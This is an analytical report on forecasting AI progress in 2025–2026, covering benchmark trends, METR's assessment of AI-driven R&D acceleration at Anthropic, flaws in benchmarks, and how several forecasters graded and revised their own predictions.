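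At the original conversion rate of roughly five points per doubling of METR's time horizon, a gain of 8 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 7.5 months, 14 points to one every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points to one every 3.7 months. The two measures therefore agree quite well, but they aren't independent, because they cover many of the same models and the conversion rate comes from comparing them.

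This record shows an acceleration if the data begin in 2022 and a straight line if they begin in late 2024. Both descriptions are correct, and forecasters using either start date will predict a gain of about 15 points for the coming year if they expect the current pace to continue. A forecaster who sees the acceleration and concludes that progress will keep speeding up will predict more than 15 points for the coming year and a still larger gain the year after.

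Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures of capability. It fitted several curves to each measure, including a straight line and a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps increasing, and compared how well they predicted data held back from the fitting. Held-back data matter because a flexible curve can match past scores closely by fitting their random ups and downs, which doesn't help it predict new scores. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

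Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, of which o3 was an early example. If that is right, a change in method raised the pace once, and the pace could stay at the new level, as it has on the index since 2024. Another change in method could raise it again, but the earlier acceleration is weak evidence about when.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence for a second acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

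The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A commentator who redrew METR's chart gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before that (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

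The confidence interval doesn't include all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR's overall estimate of a twofold speed-up compares current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

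Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR raised the estimate to 1.9 by adding newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic hasn't released those models, so a line fitted to public scores would not have included them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, known as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026.

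METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training isn't the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI's share is much less certain than the acceleration, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved in the same year without AI. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because staff gave them little thought and partly because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

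The most common objection is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it. Readers can examine the 1.9 figure and how it changes under different assumptions, but they mostly have to trust METR on the share of the speed-up due to AI.

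Mother Jones reports that critics also doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. It also contradicted Anthropic in public, finding that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is some evidence of independence, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and may not have minded a finding of rapid progress.

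The measure may exaggerate the acceleration. METR acknowledges that the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow start would make normal progress afterwards look fast, and would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. But METR also notes that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the world, and that some growth rates have recently risen further. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, describes how several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, have shortened their timelines in response to the report.

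### Telling a change of pace from noise

A lasting change in the rate of a trend is called a structural break. Even with nothing redacted, one year of scores would be limited evidence of one. In the random-walk model that Farmer and Lafond applied to technology costs, a rate estimated over T years has a standard error of K/√T, where K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The standard error of the difference between two rates is therefore

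K × √(1/T₁ + 1/T₂)

METR's earlier period lasted about 1.6 years and the later one about 1 year. The rates of 15 and 29 points a year differ by 14 points. If K is 5 points, the standard error of that difference is 6.4, and chance would rarely produce a difference 2.2 times as large as its standard error. If K is 10 points, the standard error is 12.8, and chance could easily produce the difference. With only a few important models a year, nobody can estimate K well.

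More data will be of limited help because the earlier period will always be 1.6 years long. With K at 5 points, two more years at the new pace would reduce the standard error only from 6.4 to 4.9. An ordinary straight-line fit assumes that shocks fade, which makes the slopes easier to tell apart. If shocks last, the interval will be too narrow.

Evidence for a break in the trend is also weaker if the analyst chose the break's date after seeing the scores. Any noisy series contains slow stretches followed by fast ones, and an analyst who tries every date will pick the most striking one. To allow for this, standard tests require a difference of about three standard errors instead of two. A date chosen for another reason, such as the release of the first reasoning model, doesn't need the stricter test.

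A single large improvement can also look like a faster trend. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. If it jumps 7 points and then continues at the old pace, it will be 14.5 points higher after six months. It will be higher by the same amount if its pace increases to 29 points a year. After another year, the total gain will be 29.5 points in the first case and 43.5 in the second. A forecaster looking at the data after six months couldn't tell which had happened, though her forecast for the following year depends on it.

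People disagree about Anthropic's record in this way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. That slope is about 25 points a year, slightly below METR's 29.

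The unreleased models may add less evidence than the same number of independent models would. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay infers from this that they are different versions of the same underlying models. If so, their scores share the same good or bad luck, and an analyst who counts them separately will be too confident.

A forecaster can combine the interpretations. If she gives equal weight to 15, 25 and 29 points a year, her central forecast is 23. Her interval should be wider than the interval around any one of the lines, because it has to cover the disagreement between them as well as the usual shocks.

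### How quickly tests wear out

Even a forecaster who gets the slope right may find that the test is no longer useful by the date she forecast for. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full, came out in March 2026. The table shows the best scores under standard conditions, as published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. The last column converts each score P into log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)).

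| Date | Model | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | +0.5 |

Progress sped up from about 7 percentage points a month to about 24, but in log-odds it was nearly constant, at about 1.1 a month and then 1.0. In the formula behind the Epoch index, log-odds rise in a straight line with capability, so steady progress makes scores rise slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near 100%. Three scores can't prove that this formula is right for ARC-AGI-3, but they show that a percentage score can appear to accelerate because of the shape of the scale.

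Scores also depend on how the test is set up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a second score for Astra from the same day, 99.9%. The two scores come from different harnesses; a harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it remembers. The lower score comes from a standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, and the higher one from a harness with memory features that OpenAI designed. The 37-point gap is larger than the gain from Opus 5 to Astra on the standard harness. Someone who compared Opus 5's 30.2% with Astra's 99.9% would attribute the whole improvement to six weeks of progress, when part of it came from different software. The higher figure may still be more relevant to a practical question, such as what a customer could get Astra to do.

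When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Epoch AI declared the test saturated 14 months later, in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI model had solved.

But those two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If 42% of the problems in a test were impossible to answer correctly as marked, a model that can solve 5% of sound problems would score 2.9%, and one that can solve 97.6% would score only 57%. Scores would level off below 60%, and forecasters could conclude that progress had stopped. This example exaggerates the effect, since many errors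 don't make a problem impossible, but it shows why faulty problems most distort comparisons between strong models.

SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, had similar faults. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct solution, the highest score a model could legitimately reach would be about 84%. The real limit must be higher, because models had already collectively solved 87% of the problems. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a model might pass a faulty test by reproducing the expected answer from memory.

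OpenAI published the audit in February 2026 and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for this test had been about seven points too high. Part of that miss may reflect faults in the test that the forecasters could not have known about, so it would be a mistake to treat all of it as evidence that AI had improved more slowly than they expected.

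## Forecasters who graded and revised their own predictions

Two people can look at the same trend line and change their forecasts by very different amounts, and contests and surveys rarely record why. Several people who forecast AI have published their predictions, graded them and explained each change of mind, so readers can check whether the reasons justified the size of the change.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

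Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, answered the AI Digest survey for 2025 and graded her answers in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score about a week after she answered. Her revenue forecast, about $17 billion, was little more than half the actual figure. She had overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated how useful AI would be, which is the opposite of what conventional wisdom says people do.

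In the same post, she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and extending that trend gave somewhat under 20 hours. She added a few hours because the recent pace might be faster.

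In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. One more doubling would reach 24 hours, and ten months of the year remained. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached about 32 hours by December. By early March, Cotra had abandoned her forecast. In another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she guessed that the year would end with a horizon of over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

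The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence by itself. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end was barely above the previous record. Cotra said she didn't take the number literally. She gave more weight to METR's 19 software tasks that would take people over eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, both imperfect, that would have taken a person weeks or months to write.

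Another of Cotra's reasons for expecting long horizons was that long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. Teams routinely split month-long projects among several people, though they can't usefully split an hour of debugging. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, they might manage much longer projects by splitting them up. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

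The January forecast now looks too low, but the March guess may prove too high. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra in September, about 40 hours, is at the top of Cotra's original range. If horizons double every 3.6 months, 40 hours in early September becomes about 85 by the end of December. (METR's newer tasks differ from those Cotra had in mind, so the comparison is rough.)

Part of the January error was avoidable. Cotra also forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September. The index usually rises five points for each doubling of the time horizon, so a 15-point gain implied three doublings. That would take Opus 4.5's horizon to about 39 hours, much longer than her median forecast of 24 hours. She had based the index forecast on the recent rate of progress and the horizon forecast mostly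 on the older one.

She kept her January estimate of a 10% chance that AI could take over nearly all AI research and development by the end of the year. Her test was whether the leading company could fire its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. Other forecasters told her that 10% seemed high, but by March it seemed about right to her again. She still thought that AI lacked the necessary research judgement.

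### Cotra's ten tasks

In January, Cotra had also listed ten tasks that AI could not yet do. She gave five of them about an 80% chance of being doable by AI by the end of 2026, and the other five about 20%. Her check on Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives their status on 13 August.

| Field | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
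| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent story game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

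Progress in mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's predictions. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the olympiad in July, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions with software-checked proofs. Readers objected that an agent still couldn't explain such a result well enough to write the paper by itself. Cotra thought AI had met her prediction in spirit, since she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. Logistics and video were roughly on track, and the two games categories were a bit ahead.

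She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage five of the ten tasks by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). At an even rate, it would have managed about three by mid-August. She could count three successes by then. AI was ahead of her forecast only if the disputed mathematics paper also counted, which would make four, a third more than expected.

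Cotra pointed out that she had chosen easily specified tasks, which AI tends to do better on. Two AI models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the scoring with her and scored the birthday party task differently. She didn't automatically raise her probabilities for the more extreme outcomes in response.

### The grading of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research and go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues included many numbers that could be checked later. They planned to compare events with the scenario and speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

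The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means progress was as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means it was half as fast. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
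| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 2.5 points from 72%, about a fifth of the 13-point gain the scenario predicted. Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on pace, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but be unreliable in use.

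The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the AI Futures Project averaged by category so that these wouldn't dominate. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, around the end of 2027, and at 84%, after 25 months, in about May 2027.

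One of the largest uncertainties came from an error in a chart. METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had originally drawn, but that curve was wrong. The pace was 1.04 times that of a trajectory the project's model actually produced.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. On uplift, which is closer to real-world usefulness, progress was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The AI Futures Project attributed this mainly to having since lowered its baseline, the estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. A member of the project replied to the blog that revenue, another real-world measure, had by then exceeded the scenario's prediction.

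*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more favourable. It found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described the delay as weeks rather than months. But the scenario was only about five months old in August. If five months of predicted progress took six months, the pace was 83% of what was predicted, so the review and the project's own grading differed less than their wording suggests.

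By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70–90%. Part of the increase came from removing some old predictions from the calculation, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, rather than from new progress. Revenue had far exceeded the scenario's forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario predicted $38 billion of annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had around $65 billion.

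*AI 2027* described a course of events that its authors considered especially likely, but that was faster than their median forecasts. When they published it, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms top experts was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Progress slower than the scenario therefore didn't mean that their forecasts had been wrong by the same amount.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

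The project forecasts several milestones, which news reports often confuse with one another. An automated coder is an AI so capable that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as leading human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The table shows the median dates before and after each revision.

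| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to January 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 2028 → end of 2030 | 2031 → start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 → mid-2028 | early 2032 → mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 → 2027 | about 2030 → 2027 |

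During 2025, both men moved their dates later. Kokotajlo said events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland moved his date from 2031 to 2033 after corrections to the project's forecasting model and a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. He then moved it to 2035 because of early results from a new model.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project brought its dates for an automated coder forward by about 18 months, after switching to METR's revised tasks and adding results for new AI models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new doubling time. He based the lower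 requirement on his judgement of a single AI model, rather than on a series of measurements like the one behind his new doubling time.

The August revision changed the method more than the dates. The forecasters were no longer sure how long a time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, or whether any time horizon would be enough, so they added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift. If AI multiplies programmers' speed by u, the simplest version of the uplift method assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would raise u to 20. On those estimates, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. A doubling time of 3.5 months, closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, would shorten this to 15 months.

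The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as a reason for more confidence. The project's members admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs, although Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift model. They also specified that their dates assumed AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible. They had not previously agreed on whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns, so forecasts made before and after August are not strictly comparable.

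Less than three months later, METR reported that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times due to AI (2 divided by 1.2, the pace without AI as a multiple of the earlier pace). Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

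All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development down. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. The METR report was the largest single reason, but they also tried several other ways of estimating the date:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement, without any further acceleration, gives July or September 2027.
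- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028, although staff may exaggerate it.
- Keeping only those runs of the project's forecasting model that match the 1.7 figure gives February 2027. The date becomes later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

Most of these estimates start from data about Anthropic, so they are less independent than their number suggests. The last also assumes the 1.7 is right, but METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, it would have contributed a speed-up of about 1.2, which would have surprised hardly anyone. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

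The confidence they had in August now looks misplaced. Three methods had agreed, but the same people had chosen the inputs for all three. Lifland had set his date for an automated coder later than the model's, partly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. METR's report appeared to reveal a mistake that had instead made the model's date too late.

### Company leaders' predictions

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to make this prediction checkable. Redwood took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research and development, and most remote white-collar work. The prediction will have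 failed if AI obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027.

Anthropic hadn't given a probability. Some of its statements implied more than 50% and others a good deal less, so Redwood assumed about 50%. Redwood's own estimate was 6%, because existing trends would have to speed up enormously. METR's trend implied a 50% horizon of only 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours at the end of 2026.

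Redwood didn't want to wait until 2027 for an answer. It took the timeline of *AI 2027*, compressed it to 60% of its length, and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to see what should happen before then:

| Date | What should have happened if Anthropic was right |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI speeds up research engineers by 1.8 times and usually completes day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | AI speeds them up by almost 3 times and usually completes two-week tasks |
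| September 2026 | AI speeds them up by about 5 times and usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering |

AI is well behind this timeline when measured by the length of tasks it can complete. GPT-6 Astra's horizon in September was about a working week. Redwood halved METR's horizons to estimate performance on a company's internal work, which would reduce Astra's to two or three days. Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold speed-up in informal polls, which would put the company ahead of the timeline, but METR gave those answers little weight, so the task lengths are probably better evidence.

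Redwood's sceptical forecast is also out of date. Redwood argued against Anthropic's prediction using a trend from which it expected a three-hour horizon by December 2026, but AI had reached that horizon by May. Anthropic's prediction may still fail.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. Redwood judged that this hadn't happened on time, although it called the situation complicated. It also thought the measure uninformative, because Anthropic's staff reported working only 20–40% faster even though AI was probably writing most of the code they committed.

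*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists Amodei's prediction among its misses. It also lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Only five of its 12 forecasts had been settled by August 2026, and the site aims to collect the loudest predictions, which are probably less accurate than most.

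In his October review, Todd still rated company leaders quite well, though he found them a little too optimistic. He thought a reader who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That rule is hard to apply to distant predictions. Anthropic allowed about two years for powerful AI, and allowing up to three times as long gives a range of 2027 to 2031, which few forecasters would dispute.

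### Todd's scoring and the State of AI Report

Todd compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI researchers came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Hardly anyone foresaw the progress in mathematics. One exception was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The AI critic Gary Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 prediction as "pure fantasy".

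Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI was quite possible by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. About three of his rough projections for the end of 2026 were on track, and three or four were too slow. He then made five formal forecasts as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Three were within his stated ranges, and the other two were far too low. He expected the best score on FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030, but models had almost reached that level by September 2026. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve one of the great open problems in mathematics by the end of 2027. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

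He identified two causes. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Todd misread the benchmark scores, but his halfway forecast may have been reasonable. On the Epoch index, the slow trend was about 8 points a year and the fast one about 15. If both seemed equally likely, 11.5 was a sensible central forecast, even though it would miss by 3.5 points whichever trend continued. The forecast should be judged by whether its range included both trends. Todd corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts improved afterwards.

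His claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is also too broad for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most median benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey were close to the actual results.

The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades those of the year before. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The latest set had the lowest share of full hits, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

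The report grades its own predictions and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits, which raise the latest set's score from 20% to 45% when given half credit. The predictions also have no probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration. A hit rate of 48% would be excellent if the events had a 20% chance and terrible if they had an 80% chance.

Most of the report's missed predictions came true late. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this didn't happen until about 2022. Its 2023 prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model was also too early. Through 2024, counting half credit, it scored 75% on products and company behaviour and 38% each on investment and geopolitics, though it made only four predictions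 in each of those two categories. Predictions of specific events can therefore be too early even in years when forecasts of AI benchmark scores are too low.

### Overreaction or underreaction?

The AI Futures Project presented its April 2026 revision as evidence that it was keeping its promise to update in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also revised his forecast in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he explained why he had cut his probability that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised it to just under 30%.

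Greenblatt was right to lower the probability of an early date in the first post. He had thought it quite possible that larger training runs would produce a horizon of eight hours by August, and they hadn't. METR's horizon was doubling every 135 days, faster than before, but he had allowed for something faster still. A reader asked whether he was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, and it would then be weak evidence of how good a model the company could build. The reversal a few months later makes this objection look right, but Greenblatt's argument had been about the whole of 2025.

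He changed his forecast back for reasons that went beyond a single release. Opus 4.5 and a new OpenAI coding model had both exceeded his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 did too. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, when the results were easy to check. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now looked closer to 20 times as long. He called this a clear error in his earlier predictions.

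In Augenblick and Rabin's movement test, which adds up the squares of a forecaster's changes, someone who starts at 25% should expect a total of about 0.19. Greenblatt's forecast fell ten points and then rose nearly 15, for a total of about 0.03, so the two changes are no sign of overreaction.

The revisions of November 2026 are easier to criticise as an overreaction, because they were based mainly on one heavily redacted report. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and says even people in AI safety mostly expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months. Naam, who thinks METR's horizons overstate what AI can do in real research, finds that the 80% horizon in OpenAI's internal data grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

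Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, and METR's report was about Anthropic, so both could be right. Anthropic may really have sped up more than its rivals, or it may have improved most on tasks that are easy to measure. A forecaster who can't tell which should give some weight to each, which leads to a later date than treating the 1.7 figure as settled.

Zvi Mowshowitz instead thinks the large revisions were changes that people should have made months earlier. Six weeks before METR's report, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 had already given an estimate of at least a 1.5-times speed-up, so he thinks anyone who needed a major revision after the report had probably made a mistake earlier. He also thinks some people are now going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not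 far below.

The records partly support him. Cotra's index forecast in January already implied most of the increase in the time horizon that surprised her in February. The AI Futures Project published no new dates between the Opus 5.5 document in September and METR's report in November, although the document's estimate was close to a value that was very unlikely under the project's August model. But a company's estimate of its own progress deserves less trust than an outside assessment based on internal data, so a reader could reasonably have revised their forecast part of the way in September and further in November.

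Nobody can yet say whether the larger revisions made these forecasts more accurate, because the milestones are still in the future. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland will have moved away from the right answer throughout 2025. This wouldn't show they were unreasonable, since most of the numbers they checked that year were behind the scenario's predictions. If it arrives in 2032, the November revision will look mistaken.

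Forecasters who publish grades for their own predictions are also a selected group. Most follow AI full time, and those who did badly can choose not to publish. They also choose when to check. Cotra returned to her time-horizon forecast ten months early because progress had surprised her. If the forecast had been too high instead, she might not have checked it until December.

Many of these forecasters also rely on one another. Redwood's post about Anthropic thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion. In August, Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for coding uplift than the staff surveys suggested, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. When several of them shorten their forecasts in the same month, the shared change is weaker evidence than it would be from people who had worked separately.

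## Studies of AI in use whose models have been superseded

In 2025, Eli Lifland moved his forecasts for advanced AI to later dates, partly because of a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Such trials measure whether people get more done with AI, which no benchmark score can show. But they take so long that better models are usually available by the time the results come out, so readers have to work out how much of the finding still applies.

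### How long an experiment takes

Researchers have to design the experiment, choose the models, get ethical approval, recruit and train the participants, run the trial, analyse the data and write up the results. If they want a journal to publish the results, they then have to wait for reviewers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. A new model had been taking the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index about every seven weeks, so a reader in February could expect about five changes of leader since the start of the trial. The available models also changed during the trial, as participants gained access to GPT-5 six weeks after the start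 and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end.

A gap of six months between test and publication is fairly typical. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, the best score on the Epoch index rises by about seven points in that time, equivalent to roughly one and a half doublings of METR's time horizon. New models may also be coming out more often. In July 2026, Ethan Mollick wrote in *The twilight of the chatbots*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that the leading American companies were releasing better models faster than ever.

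### METR's trial with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the METR trial that influenced Lifland. The trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

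The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look more productive by splitting one job into several smaller ones. Studies that count lines of code or completed jobs are open to this kind of distortion.

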